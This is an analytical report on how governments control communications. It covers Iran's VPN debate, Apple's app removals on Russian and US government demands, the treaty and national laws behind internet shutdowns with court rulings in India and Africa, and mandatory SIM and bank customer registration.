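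The same report quotes Iran's first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, who called blocking ineffective. He said the mass use of VPNs had weakened the state's control over the security of its own networks, and that Iran had faced the consequences in the recent wars. This is a security argument against denial. Blocking had reduced Iran's capacity for surveillance by pushing traffic onto encrypted connections to foreign servers, where the government could not watch it.

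Others in Tehran wanted more control. In the same week, lawmakers received a new bill to limit internet access, which critics compared to an earlier one abandoned after a public outcry, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill* (2026). In October, *Iran Regime Revives Internet Control Plan as Power Struggle Deepens* (Aslani, 2026) described a revived plan for wider surveillance and identity checks on users. Aslani writes for Iran News Update, an outlet hostile to the government, so the account needs some caution, but it matches RFE/RL's report that the government was reviving an older scheme.

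Identity checks would let governments license internet access instead of cutting everyone off. A blackout hurts banks, exporters and ministries along with protesters, and Egypt's government may have spared Noor in 2011 to protect the stock exchange. A provider that knows who each customer is can exempt people individually. Some Iranian officials and journalists already have "white" SIM cards that bypass the filters. Extending such privileges to approved businesses and professions would let the government keep everyone else behind the filters with much less damage to the economy. Britain did something similar in the First World War, when it banned private telegraph codes and then allowed the use of codebooks it had approved.

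Iran had not clearly completed that change by December 2026, but access already depended partly on what users could pay. *Iran Regime’s Internet Restrictions Threaten Universities, Scientific Progress, and Young People’s Future* (Novak, 2026) reported in November that rising costs were making access unaffordable for students. *Iran’s Internet* (Novak, 2026), published on 1 December, described more expensive and more restricted connections and a profitable black market in VPNs. Both articles appeared in Iran News Update.

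## App-store removals

Governments that block websites also want to keep people from getting VPNs, and on iPhones they can do much of this through Apple. Its App Store is the only official source of iPhone software in most countries, so new users cannot get an app once Apple removes it. Removal from Google's Play Store has less effect, because Android users can install apps from elsewhere. Apple allows rival iPhone stores in the European Union but not in Russia, according to Meduza's *Roskomnadzor says it isn't blocking the App Store* (2026). Estimates of the iPhone's share of Russian smartphones range from 24 to 42 percent.

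Apple runs separate stores for 175 countries and regions. When a government demands a removal, Apple takes the app out of that country's store and leaves it in the others. Copies already installed keep running but receive no more updates, whereas a cloud company's cut-off stops a customer's work at once. The lack of updates matters most for VPNs, which gradually stop working as the authorities find new ways to block them.

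Apple set up its review of apps to keep out fraud and poor software. According to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, Apple removed 166,899 apps that year, more than half of them for fraud. Governments demanded the removal of 2,045, which they could do only because Apple already checked every app.

### How a demand reaches the developer

Roskomnadzor, Russia's media and internet regulator, keeps a register of banned online material under a federal law on information. To have an app removed, it sends a demand to Apple. Between 2022 and 2024 Apple removed 190 apps at the regulator's request, and in 182 cases the regulator cited legislation on blocking websites, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Apple reveals it bowed to Kremlin pressure to remove 190 apps*. The grounds in that legislation include incitement to terrorism and publishing material from "undesirable organisations".

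On 4 July 2024 Apple's review team told two VPN services, Red Shield VPN and Le VPN, in identically worded messages that it would remove their apps "per demand from Roskomnadzor", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Forces Apple to Remove VPNs From App Store* (2024). The messages referred to content that was illegal in Russia. VPN apps contain no articles or videos, but they may have counted as illegal content because Roskomnadzor had been able since March 2024 to ban websites that explain how to reach blocked media. By 6 July neither app was in the Russian store.

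Le VPN asked Roskomnadzor for an explanation and filed an appeal, according to The Record's *Apple reportedly removes 25 VPN services from Russian App Store*. Red Shield said that Russia had blocked thousands of its servers over six years without stopping its Russian users, and that Apple had now done the job "much more effectively". Red Shield was harmed by the removals, but its explanation is plausible, because a VPN company can replace a blocked server but cannot restore an app that Apple has removed from its store.

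The procedure had changed little by March 2026, when Apple hid more than two dozen VPN apps from Russian users. Roskomnadzor cited paragraph 7 of Article 15.1 of the information law, and Apple again told a developer that its app contained illegal content, according to www1.ru's *Apple removes dozens of blocking bypass apps from Russian App Store* (2026).

### Apple's figures

Apple removed seven apps at the Russian government's demand in 2022 and 1,213 in 2025. The table combines Apple's 2025 report with the earlier figures in heise online's *Apple's App Store transparency report*.

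| Apps removed on government demand | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 12 | 171 | 1,213 |
| China (mainland) | 1,285 | 1,307 | 196 |
| South Korea | 103 | 79 | 108 |

Vietnam came second in 2025, with 335.

These totals are a poor measure of political censorship. Of China's 1,307 removals in 2024, 1,131 were games without the licence that Chinese law requires, and all but one of South Korea's in 2023 were games with the wrong age rating. China's total for 2025 is close to its number of removals for other reasons in 2023 (218) and 2024 (176), so the fall could be explained by a near end to removals of unlicensed games.

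Russia's increase probably reflects censorship. Apple does not name the removed apps, but the Russian investigative outlet iStories believes they were mainly VPNs. Google's figures support this, since Roskomnadzor sent the company 801 demands in 2025 to remove tools for bypassing blocks, according to Meduza's *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia's internet regulator's request in 2025*.

The count also misses apps that never reached the store. Apple removed all VPNs from its Chinese store in 2017 and has kept them out since, so that store could be the strictest in the world and still have few reported removals. Apple rejected 495,673 submissions on legal grounds in 2025, but did not specify in its summary which countries' laws were involved. The summary also leaves out apps that developers withdrew because they expected trouble, much as reporters in 1862 stopped writing commentaries that the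 telegraph censor would not pass.

### Twenty-five VPNs or fifty-eight

In July 2024 Roskomnadzor told the Russian news agency Interfax that Apple had removed 25 VPN apps at its request. AppleCensorship, a project that tests whether apps are available in each of Apple's national stores, checked the claim by comparing the last test that found each app in the Russian store with the first that did not. Its report, *Unveiling the Extent of VPN App Removals by Apple* (2024), found that 58 VPN apps had probably disappeared between the start of July and 18 September. Many disappeared in groups on the same few days, which would be unlikely if developers had each decided on their own to leave Russia.

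The project offered two explanations. Roskomnadzor may have demanded more removals than it admitted, or Apple may have over-complied by removing more apps than Roskomnadzor asked for.

Dates explain part of the gap. Roskomnadzor gave its figure in early July, and 45 of the 58 apps disappeared after 7 July, so the regulator could have reported its first batch truthfully and then sent further demands without announcing them. Apple attributed 171 Russian removals in 2024 to government demands, enough to include all 58, which also points towards undisclosed demands. This is not proof, because Apple does not name the apps, but on this evidence the Russian case shows secrecy more clearly than over-compliance.

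AppleCensorship also found that 98 of the 348 VPN apps it tracked were missing from the Russian App Store. Novaya Gazeta Europe misreads this finding by listing all 98 among Apple's removals in 2024. Fourteen had been missing since before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and may never have been available in Russia. Another 17 had disappeared by March 2024, some perhaps because their developers withdrew them.

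### Whether Apple could refuse

Apple defends the removals by saying it obeys local law because refusing could end its App Store in Russia. It told reporters in late 2024 that the US government had encouraged it to stay because "democratic principles are best aided through the availability of these services".

This argument gets weaker as the removals continue. Besides the VPNs, Apple removed Foton-2024, an app that the late opposition leader Alexei Navalny's foundation had made for that year's presidential election. The app chose at random which of Vladimir Putin's three opponents a user should vote for. Apple also removed two apps belonging to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, a broadcaster funded by the US Congress. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Apple removes US-funded news app from its Russia store* (2024) called for their return. Red Shield accused Apple of "hypocrisy and cowardice".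 Critics can fairly ask how many such apps Apple could remove before its presence in Russia stopped serving the democratic principles it invoked.

Google's experience in Russia is a partial test of what happens when a company refuses to remove apps. Android versions of the VPN apps that Apple hid in March 2026 were still in the Play Store at the time, and Google kept operating in Russia. But the research project OONI found that connections to the Play Store in Russia had often failed for months, and only about 20 percent succeeded on 20 July. Few users complained, so the effect of these failures is unclear. Blocking the Play Store is also less useful to Roskomnadzor, because Android users can install apps from elsewhere.

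Apple did defy Russia by removing Russian apps to comply with Western sanctions. On 3 June 2026 it removed Max, a messaging app that the Russian state promotes, and later that month it removed the other apps of Max's owner, VK, which runs Russia's largest social network. Russia's antimonopoly service threatened to fine Apple up to 4 billion rubles if it did not meet the service's demands, including the preinstallation of Russian software, by 15 July, but Apple did not comply.

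Connections to Apple's website began failing the next day, and connections to the App Store began failing two days after that. By 20 July only about half of the attempts to reach the store succeeded. Roskomnadzor denied blocking it, but users could get through with a VPN, which would not have helped if the fault had been Apple's. The disruption seems to have been limited, since only 3 percent of the nearly 24,000 readers who answered Meduza's poll said the store did not work for them.

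Apple therefore had some reason to fear losing its Russian store, but Russia appears to have stopped well short of closing it when Apple refused a demand. Apple also had little choice about complying with the sanctions, because it is an American company and has far more to lose from breaking American law.

### A removal by statute

All 39 removals that Apple recorded for the United States in 2025 were of apps from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. In 2024 Congress ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok by 19 January 2025. After that date, companies such as Apple and Google would face enormous fines for distributing ByteDance's apps, according to MacRumors' *Apple Explains Why It Removed TikTok From the App Store* (2025). ByteDance did not sell, and Apple removed the apps on the eve of the deadline. Apple published a notice that named the law and warned users that downloads, updates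 and purchases would stop.

TikTok also shut off its American service, but only for about 18 hours. On 20 January the newly inaugurated President Trump signed an order telling the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. Apple waited until 13 February to restore the apps. The order did not change the law, so Apple was relying on a promise that the government would not prosecute it, just as ITT and RCA did when they supplied telegrams to the Army in 1947.

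In January 2026 ByteDance moved TikTok's American business into a joint venture with non-Chinese investors and kept a 19.9 percent stake. Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, observes that the outcome closely resembles a plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier. ByteDance still owns the algorithm that chooses what users see and licenses a copy to the new company, according to a Congressional Research Service analysis that Legis1 summarises.

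The threat of removal led to a change of ownership, but it is less clear whether that change addressed the fear of Chinese influence that had prompted the law. In May 2026 Senator Edward Markey complained in a *Letter to TikTok USDS* that the venture had disclosed little about its safeguards against manipulation. In July, government lawyers concluded that federal employees could again use TikTok on official devices. The commentator Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt that this contradicts a separate law that still bans it there.

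### A removal by request

Apple removed ICEBlock from its App Store in October 2025, though no statute or court order required it to. The app let people report where they had seen officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants. On 2 October, Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that the Justice Department had contacted Apple, "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app from their App Store", and that Apple had done so.

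Apple also removed two similar apps that month, Red Dot and Eyes Up. It told the developers that it had received information from law enforcement and that their apps broke its guideline against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content", according to AppleInsider's *ICE monitoring app takedowns violated the First Amendment*. Eyes Up was an archive of user-recorded videos that its staff checked before publication, and it did not show where officers were. Apple rejected its developer's appeal.

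ICEBlock's developer, Joshua Aaron, sued Bondi and other officials in December 2025. Calvert (2026) explains in *Free Speech, Jawboning, and Aaron v. Bondi* that two 2024 Supreme Court decisions set the legal framework for the case. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, the court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, it rejected a similar complaint because the plaintiffs had not shown that officials caused the social media companies' decisions.

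The government argues that Aaron has the same problem, because Apple may have had its own reasons for removing the app, and that the officials made no threats. Aaron replies that Bondi publicly took credit for the removal and that four officials' warnings of an investigation led to the abandonment of an Android version. The court had not ruled on the government's motion to dismiss by mid-November 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*.

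Apple's reliance on its own guideline helps the government because officials can describe the removal as the company's choice. The developers in Russia at least had a letter naming the regulator behind the demand.

Mark Hodges, who created Eyes Up, and Kassandra Rosado, who ran a Facebook group about ICE sightings in Chicago, filed a parallel lawsuit in February 2026 that went further. In April Judge Jorge Alonso found that officials had probably violated the First Amendment through "thinly veiled threats" and barred them from pressuring the companies, formally or informally. Focal News reported in *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026) that the government agreed in November to make the ban permanent.

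The order did not require Apple to restore Eyes Up. The Indiana Lawyer reported after the April ruling that the decision was now entirely up to the companies. In mid-November the app was available from its website and Google Play, which suggests that Apple had not restored it.

| | ByteDance's apps, January 2025 | ICEBlock, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What Apple acted on | An act of Congress, backed by fines | A demand from the attorney general |
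| Reason Apple gave | The act, by name | Its own content guideline |
| Included in Apple's count of government demands | Yes, 39 apps | No |
| Result | Apple restored the apps after 25 days, under an executive order | Lawsuit undecided in mid-November 2026 |

ICEBlock is a better example of over-compliance than the Russian VPNs, because no law required Apple to remove it. Apple may have feared retaliation, or it may have believed the claim that the app endangered officers. Apple's annual report doesn't count the removals of ICEBlock and the two similar apps as responses to government demands, so its figures understate how many removals officials obtain, at least in the United States. The number of other apps that companies have removed after a private call from an official is unknown.

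### Getting round a removal

Apple removes apps country by country, so the simplest way to get one back is to switch an Apple account to a country where the app is still available. Red Shield advised its Russian users to do this in 2024.

In March 2026, users in the United States found that they could no longer download ByteDance's Chinese apps even with a foreign account, according to iDrop News' *The Great ByteDance Blockade*. Apple declined to explain the change, but it must be checking something besides the account's country, probably the phone's location. If it applied the same check to removals in Russia, Red Shield's advice would stop working.

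Russian users face other obstacles. On 1 April 2026 mobile carriers stopped letting customers add money to their Apple accounts from their phone bills. The Moscow Times (2026) cited reports that the government had ordered this to press Apple to restore Russian apps it had removed because of sanctions. The change made it harder to pay for a VPN through Apple. By mid-April major Russian websites and apps were also restricting visitors who were using a VPN, so people who had one had to keep turning it off.

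Android users can install a removed app directly from its developer's website. The Kyiv Independent's *Apple removes Russia's biggest social network from App Store* reported that when Apple removed VK's apps, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov told Russians to "switch to Android". Switching would also make it easier to install the VPNs that Roskomnadzor had persuaded Apple to remove.

Russia has also demanded that Apple allow rival stores on iPhones there so that VK's apps can return. Roskomnadzor could police a Russian-run store at least as easily as Apple's. But if Apple let Russians install software from anywhere, as Android does, the VPNs could come back along with VK.

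## Who may order a cut-off and who can overturn it

Governments that cut off telephone or internet service can usually cite a law, and some of those laws date from the telegraph era. By contrast, no statute required Apple to remove ICEBlock.

### A treaty right from 1865

Twenty states signed the first International Telegraph Convention in Paris on 17 May 1865, founding what is now the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). They recognised everyone's right to use the international telegraph and promised to keep messages secret, but reserved the right to stop private telegrams. Several European states had already agreed in the 1850s that they could block messages they considered immoral or a threat to public security, according to ITU's *Paris, 1865* (2015).

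ITU's *Convention télégraphique internationale de Paris (1865) et Règlement de service international (1865)* set conditions on a state's right to stop a telegram. The state had to tell the sender immediately, and the sender could appeal to the central telegraph administration, whose decision was final. A government could also suspend the whole service for an indefinite time if it informed the other governments.

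Both powers survive in the ITU Constitution, the treaty that member states adopted in 1992 and have amended since.

| | 1865 convention | ITU Constitution today |
|---|---|---|
| What a state may stop | Private telegrams that seem dangerous to its security, or contrary to its laws, public order or morals | The same, and "any other private telecommunications" on the same grounds |
| Whom it must tell | The sender | For telegrams, the office of origin, unless telling it seems dangerous to state security; for anything else, nobody |
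| Appeal | To the central telegraph administration | None in these articles |
| Suspending the service | No time limit; other governments must be told | No time limit; other member states must be told |
| Liability to users | None | None, "particularly as regards claims for damages" |

Early on, senders lost the right to be told of a cut-off. When member states revised the convention in 1875, they moved matters of detail into separate regulations and dropped the duty to inform the sender from the article. They later extended the cut-off power to newer services but kept the remaining duty of notice only for telegrams, which hardly anyone uses now.

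The ITU Constitution does not authorise shutdowns. Member states "reserve" a right that they regard as already theirs, and they must use it "in accordance with their national law". Human rights treaties also limit that right. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects free expression, but allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary for purposes such as national security. Access Now (2024) therefore overstated the case when it cited the covenant in comments to the Indian government and said that international law does not permit internet shutdowns. Still, a government cannot justify a shutdown by citing the ITU articles alone.

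Removing those articles would require two-thirds of the delegations to vote for it at a conference that normally meets every four years. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the conference last met in November 2026, when 179 member states agreed on priorities that included artificial intelligence, network resilience and space communications.

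### India's telegraph law

India shows how a national power of this kind can outlast both the telegraph and the government that created it. In 1857 much of northern India rebelled against the British East India Company. The telegraph helped the British suppress the rebellion, although the rebels destroyed so much of it that fewer than 2,500 miles of working wire remained by January 1858. The colonial government then set out to tighten its control of the network. An act of 1860 gave it a monopoly on telegraph lines and let it take over any line in a public emergency, and an act of 1867 added "public safety" as a ground for taking over lines.

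Britain's Telegraph Act of 1863 specified who could authorise a takeover, and the authorisation expired unless renewed. The Indian act of 1867 had neither safeguard. India's Telegraph Act of 1885 kept the monopoly and the emergency powers, along with a power from 1876 to intercept messages.

Independent India kept the 1885 act. When Parliament amended its emergency section in 1972, the opposition politician Lal Krishna Advani asked why India still had a law that the British had passed to protect themselves from criticism. The communications minister replied that nobody had reported any misuse. Three years later, Indira Gandhi's government declared a state of emergency and used the section to spy on opponents, journalists and members of her own party. In 1997 the Supreme Court upheld the power to intercept calls but required senior officials to approve interceptions and other officials to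 review them.

The Indian government used the same model for internet shutdowns. Until 2017, local magistrates often ordered them under a general power to deal with urgent dangers. That year the government issued rules under the 1885 act that required an order from the national or a state home secretary, and review by a committee.

### The Anuradha Bhasin ruling

In August 2019 the Indian government revoked the special constitutional status of Jammu and Kashmir and cut off communications there. Anuradha Bhasin, a newspaper editor, challenged the shutdown. On 10 January 2020 the Supreme Court held that the constitution protects free speech and trade over the internet, so any restriction must be proportionate, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim, is necessary, and goes no further than the aim requires. It also required governments to publish every shutdown order so that people could challenge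 it in court. The 2017 rules allowed only "temporary" suspensions but set no maximum length, and the court ruled that an indefinite suspension was "impermissible".

The court did not restore the connection but told a government-appointed committee to review the orders in light of the ruling. The ban on 4G mobile internet in Kashmir lasted 18 months, ending about a year after the judgment.

### The new act and the old orders

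Parliament replaced the 1885 act with the Telecommunications Act in December 2023, and new suspension rules took effect on 22 November 2024. The rules limit an order to 15 days and to a clearly defined area. Officials must give reasons, publish the order and send it to a review committee within 24 hours. But a separate section of the act lets the central government suspend any service on national security grounds, and the act does not define national security.

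SFLC.in, an Indian legal services organisation, reviewed shutdown orders from 2025 and early 2026 and found that a significant number still cited the old 1885 act or 2017 rules. They included orders from Manipur in June 2025, the Bareilly district of Uttar Pradesh in October, and several districts of Assam between October and January. A district police chief in Bihar suspended internet services in February 2025 without citing any law. Some of the Assam orders were to last "until further orders", which both the new rules and the Supreme Court forbid.

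SFLC.in does not give the share of all orders that had these faults, and it notes that most states do specify how long a shutdown will last. Citing the wrong law may not always make an order invalid, since a court could find that the new act gave the official the same power. But an official who copies an old template is unlikely to have checked the order against the new limits. A March 2023 order in Bihar blocked Google+, a social network that had closed in 2019. The Internet Society's *Unlawful Expansion of Internet Shutdown Powers in India*, which SFLC.in wrote, cites this order as a breach of the 2024 rules, although the order predates them. It is still good evidence that nobody had carefully read the list of services to be blocked.

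### Why India's count fell

India had 65 shutdowns in 2025, its lowest total since 2017, but the new rules can explain only part of the fall. Access Now counted 116 in 2023 and 84 in 2024, so most of the drop came by the end of 2024, when the rules had been in force for less than six weeks. The timing of the Supreme Court's ruling does not match the fall either, because the count of 116 came three years after it.

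The end of a long shutdown in Manipur may matter more. In 2023, during ethnic violence, the state's government kept its population offline for nearly seven months by issuing 44 orders in succession. Access Now generally counts decisions rather than days. If it counted each of those orders as a shutdown, their end would account for most of the fall from 116 to 65.

The courts may have had some effect locally. In September 2024 the state of Jharkhand cut off the internet for nearly 12 hours during a recruitment exam. The state's High Court took up the case on a Sunday, while the shutdown was under way, and barred further exam shutdowns without its permission until it had decided the case. The order may have prevented some shutdowns in Jharkhand in 2025, but it did not bind other states. Some of the recorded fall in shutdowns may also not be real, because officials still don't publish most orders,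 though there is no sign that secrecy increased in 2025.

### Rulings in Africa

In January 2019 Zimbabwe's High Court ruled that a shutdown during protests over fuel prices was illegal, and operators restored full access. The court found that the security minister had no authority to issue the order under the interception law that the government relied on, so it did not have to decide whether an order signed by the right official would have been lawful.

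The court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) hears human rights complaints directly from individuals, but it often rules long after the event. In June 2020 it found that Togo had violated freedom of expression by cutting off the internet during protests in September 2017, and that no Togolese law had authorised the shutdown. It ordered the government to compensate the applicants and prevent it from happening again. Yet Togo's authorities slowed the internet every day for more than two months in 2025.

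In May 2025 the same court ruled against Senegal over its 2023 shutdowns of mobile internet during protests in support of the opposition leader Ousmane Sonko. By the time of the ruling, Sonko was prime minister. If Senegal has fewer shutdowns in the next few years, the change of government will explain the decline at least as well as the ruling does.

### Speed and review

Governments argue that violence spreads faster than courts can act. Manipur warned in its November 2023 orders that "anti-social elements" might use social media to spread hate speech and inflame the public. The draft of India's 2024 rules let a lower-ranking official order a cut-off in "unavoidable circumstances" if the proper authority confirmed it within 24 hours. Officials may also have intelligence that they cannot safely publish.

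Critics reply that the secrecy goes far beyond what an emergency requires. People in India often learn of a shutdown only when their phones stop working, and SFLC.in obtained many of the orders it studied only through freedom of information requests. The stated reasons are often so general that they would fit almost any order. Access Now argues that people have already lost their income by the time a court has heard the government's reasons, and India has no established procedure for compensating them.

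The argument that officials must act quickly is strongest in the first day or two of a riot, when a wrong decision either way could lead to deaths, though research on India suggests that shutdowns increase riots. It cannot justify a seven-month shutdown, or one for an exam whose date officials set well in advance. A law could let the government act first but require it to persuade a judge within days. El Salvador had a rule like this for cutting off communications used for extortion, under which a court had to confirm the order within 72 hours.

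Few countries require even that. Open Net's *Internet shutdown and social media platform blocking in Indo-Pacific*, by a South Korean internet-freedom group, surveyed the laws of 55 countries using reports from 2017 and 2018:

- In 21 countries the basis for a shutdown was the operator's licence or a breach of regulations, or else the state owned the main providers.
- In 18 it was a broad ground such as national security or public order.
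- Only Montenegro and El Salvador required a court's approval for every shutdown.
- Only Germany and South Africa gave internet providers an internal appeal.

Licences are a common legal basis for cut-offs because mobile operators need the state's permission to use radio frequencies, and fixed-line companies need it to run cables under streets. The survey omits a section of the US Communications Act that lets the president close wire communication facilities in a war or under threat of one, and so lists the United States among the countries with no legal basis. Lawyers disagree about how far that section, written for telephones and telegraphs, covers the internet.

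### What has limited shutdowns in practice

Published orders have helped people challenge shutdowns, but there is little evidence that publication alone deters officials. The Calcutta High Court compared a West Bengal order with the review committee's approval of it and found that the committee's reasons did not support the order. But Manipur's government posted its orders on its website throughout 2023 and kept renewing them. The effect of publication therefore depends on whether someone can sue and a court is willing to act.

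Expiry dates have limited shutdowns less than their supporters hoped. Manipur's 44 orders lasted about five days on average, so a 15-day limit would have changed little. Access Now proposed banning a new order for the same area until an independent review had taken place, but the 2024 rules contain no such ban, so India has not tested the idea. Shutdowns without an expiry date can also be short. In Assam's Karbi Anglong districts, officials lifted an open-ended suspension after several days, when they judged the area calmer. An expiry date does at least require a new signed order to continue a shutdown, which may matter more when officials have neglected to lift one.

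The evidence best supports review by a court that can act during a shutdown. In Zimbabwe and Jharkhand, judges intervened within days or hours and service returned. Review by officials has a poor record, and India's review committees consist entirely of officials. Legislatures have usually acted too late. The House committee reported on Washington's telegraph censors in 1862, after the War Department had replaced them, and the Church Committee examined SHAMROCK thirty years after it began.

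The evidence that courts restrain shutdowns consists of a handful of cases, and those in which a judge upheld a shutdown or declined to hear the complaint attract less notice. Governments can also easily avoid a requirement for court approval that covers only some cut-offs. Kazakhstan needed a court's approval to cut off an operator for breaking its licence, but not to act in an emergency, and in January 2022 it shut down the internet nationwide during mass protests. Comparing countries with and without such a requirement would not settle how much it achieves, because governments that accept it were probably already less inclined to cut people off.

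## Making phone and bank customers identify themselves

A government that knows who holds each phone number can question or disconnect one person instead of a whole district. Most governments now require phone companies to identify customers before connecting them, and banks have had a similar duty for longer. These are called know-your-customer (KYC) rules, and they often also require companies to report on their customers.

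### How SIM registration works

Mobile operators want to know who their monthly customers are, because those customers owe them money. Prepaid customers owe nothing, so operators have little commercial reason to ask for their names. At the end of 2020, 72 percent of mobile subscriptions were prepaid, according to *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* by GSMA, the operators' trade body.

Where registration is compulsory, the seller records the buyer's name and identity document before the number works. Comparitech's *Which governments impose SIM-card registration laws to collect data on their citizens?* counts more than 160 countries with such a rule in 2024-25, about 35 of which also take fingerprints or a face scan. Cullen International's *19 EU countries mandate the registration of prepaid customers* (2025) reports that 19 of 28 European countries studied require registration for prepaid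 customers. Britain and the United States do not require it.

Privacy International's *SIM Card Registration* finds that in 81 percent of countries the customer's registration record stays with the operator. In 6 percent the operator has to share it with the state, and in 12 percent the operator checks the customer's details against a state database. According to Comparitech, police need a warrant to access the records in Nigeria but not in Tanzania.

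A warrant rule may protect people less than it seems to. When Nigeria's security agencies gained access to records linking SIM cards to national identity numbers, campaigners objected that there were no checks on how the agencies used them. The communications ministry ignored the campaigners' freedom of information request, according to HumAngle's *Assessing Nigeria’s Digital Battle Against Insecurity Through NIN-SIM Linkage*.

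Operators disconnect unregistered numbers. Uganda suspended more than 1.4 million SIM cards in late 2023 because their owners had not linked them to biometric data. Some countries also punish the customer, and in Tanzania the penalty can be a year in prison.

### Mexico's three registries

Mexico introduced a SIM registry in 2009 and repealed it three years later. An assessment had found that it did not help prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes it targeted, according to a GSMA report quoted in Statewatch's *UK history repeats itself with calls to introduce mandatory SIM registration*. In 2021 Congress created a second registry, which would have held biometric data. The Supreme Court struck it down in April 2022 as a disproportionate intrusion on privacy.

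President Claudia Sheinbaum's government proposed a third phone registration scheme in February 2025. Reforma (2025) reported that it would tie each line to an official identity document, such as a voter card, or to the CURP, Mexico's population-register number. Its stated aim is to end anonymity and reduce extortion and fraud, according to Cuarto Poder's *Estas líneas deben registrarse antes del 30 de noviembre* (2026).

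The telecoms regulator set registration deadlines by the last digit of the phone number. By the first deadline, in August 2026, customers had registered 78.9 percent of the 12.3 million lines ending in 0, and at least 2.5 million users lost service, according to El Financiero's *¿'Rebelión' en el registro de líneas móviles?* (2026). Customers reported faults on the operators' registration websites, so the missed registrations may not all be part of the "rebellion" in the headline. A suspended line can still make emergency calls and receive earthquake alerts, and full service returns once its owner registers.

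By 5 December people had linked 107.8 million lines, which the regulator put at 89.9 percent of its target. It had first removed about 25 million disused lines, according to El Imparcial's *CRT reporta 107,828,727 líneas celulares vinculadas en México* (2026). The percentage depends heavily on which lines count:

| Compared with | Lines | Share linked |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator's target | about 120 million | 90% |
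| The target plus the disused lines | about 145 million | 74% |
| A market research firm's estimate of active lines, June 2026 | 157 million | 69% |

Removing dead numbers is reasonable if they really are dead, but the market estimate of active lines exceeds the target by 37 million.

Phone companies registered some customers automatically. Gutiérrez (2026) reported in *Hola, tu línea ya está vinculada a tu CURP* that users of Telefónica, AT&T and Izzi complained in June that the companies had linked their lines to their identities without asking. The regulator had allowed this for monthly contracts, where the company already knew who the customer was.

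The threat of disconnection does not seem to have become more effective over time. Just after the 30 November deadline for lines ending in 7, 80.8 percent of them had been linked, barely more than in the first group in August. The other 2.1 million could be suspended, according to Unomásuno's *Más de 2 millones de líneas celulares terminadas en 7* (2026). The last deadlines are 15 and 31 December.

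### Whether registration reduces crime

Little of the evidence separates the effect of registration from other changes that happened at the same time. The Philippine police reported 42.9 percent less cybercrime after the country's registration law took full effect, according to Manila Bulletin's *SIM card registration works*. Extortion rose by 40 percent under Mexico's first registry, according to *From anonymity to accountability*, a blog post by the telecoms software company Cerillion. Both figures compare one country before and after registration, so they could also reflect changes in policing, crime reporting, or crime trends unrelated to registration. Taken as measures of registration's effect, they point in opposite directions. A Philippine police official quoted in the Manila Bulletin article still wanted a comprehensive study.

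GSMA reported in 2013 that it knew of no evidence that registration reduces crime, and its *Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Cards* (2016) still reported none. GSMA has an interest in that conclusion because its members pay for registration and lose customers to it. *Missed Connections*, a law-journal article, also reports that governments nearly always cite security but have offered no evidence of a benefit. This lack of evidence doesn't show that registration has no effect, since a registry might help solve some crimes without changing national statistics.

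Nigeria's experience suggests that SIM registration may help solve few crimes. Investigators there can match the phone number used for a ransom call to a national identity record. According to one account in Biometric Update's *Nigeria struggles to utilize biometric SIM registration to ID criminals*, this had succeeded in three kidnapping investigations. Isa Ali Pantami, the former minister who pushed the policy through, says it works and that the security agencies need to use it properly. He may be right, but every customer loses their anonymity even if the police seldom search the registry.

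The best-measured effect of these rules is harm to household businesses. In *Mobile infrastructure and rural business enterprises*, Annan and Sanoh (2017) studied households in Niger after a registration mandate led to SIM cards being deactivated. They estimated that losing mobile service made a household about 33 percentage points less likely to run a business outside farming, and the harm may have been greater for women.

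### Borrowed numbers, new uses and missing papers

A criminal can avoid registration by using a number in someone else's name. In Tanzania, criminals buy SIM cards that are already registered, and the vendors who register them face little quality control, according to The Citizen's *Has simcard registration achieved objective?*. Mexican extortionists reportedly used up to 18 cards in their schemes. Criminals can also use a SIM card from a country without registration, since it can roam on local networks. North Korea deactivates tourists' SIM cards when they leave so that they cannot pass them on to residents.

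People without papers use the same methods for innocent reasons. *User Experiences with Third-Party SIM Cards and ID Registration* (2023) reports interviews in Kenya and Tanzania with people who used cards registered to others. One had lost an identity document and could not get a SIM card with a photocopy. If either the real owner or the borrower of a number commits a crime, the registry points to the wrong person. Still, most of those interviewed strongly supported registration because they thought it helped trace fraudsters, and the debate over privacy tends to overlook this support.

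The clearest example of mission creep is Taiwan, which registered SIM cards to help investigate crime. It later required foreigners to buy a card at the airport so it could track them in quarantine, according to Rappler's *How other countries implement SIM card registration*. China has gone further by requiring a phone number to open social media and chat accounts, so a SIM record identifies the person behind each account. Rappler also lists Tanzanians arrested over posts about their president, but a well-known activist is easy to find without a registry.

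Leaks expose the records to uses that no government planned. Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws* lists a leak of 1.3 billion Indonesian registration records. Governments rarely give such records up, but in December 2024 ministers in Mauritius withdrew the registration requirement and told operators to delete the photographs they had stored.

### From drug money to sanctions

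A bank has to verify a new customer's identity, watch the account for unusual payments, and report suspicions to a government office without telling the customer. These duties began as a way to fight drug money. In 1986 the United States made money laundering a crime and Britain acted against drug money. In 1989 the G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international rules. FATF extended them to the proceeds of other serious crimes in 1996, to terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2012 to the financing of weapons of mass destruction, which involves enforcing UN sanctions. Governments could add each purpose at little extra cost because banks were already collecting the information. FATF began as a temporary body and became permanent in 2019.

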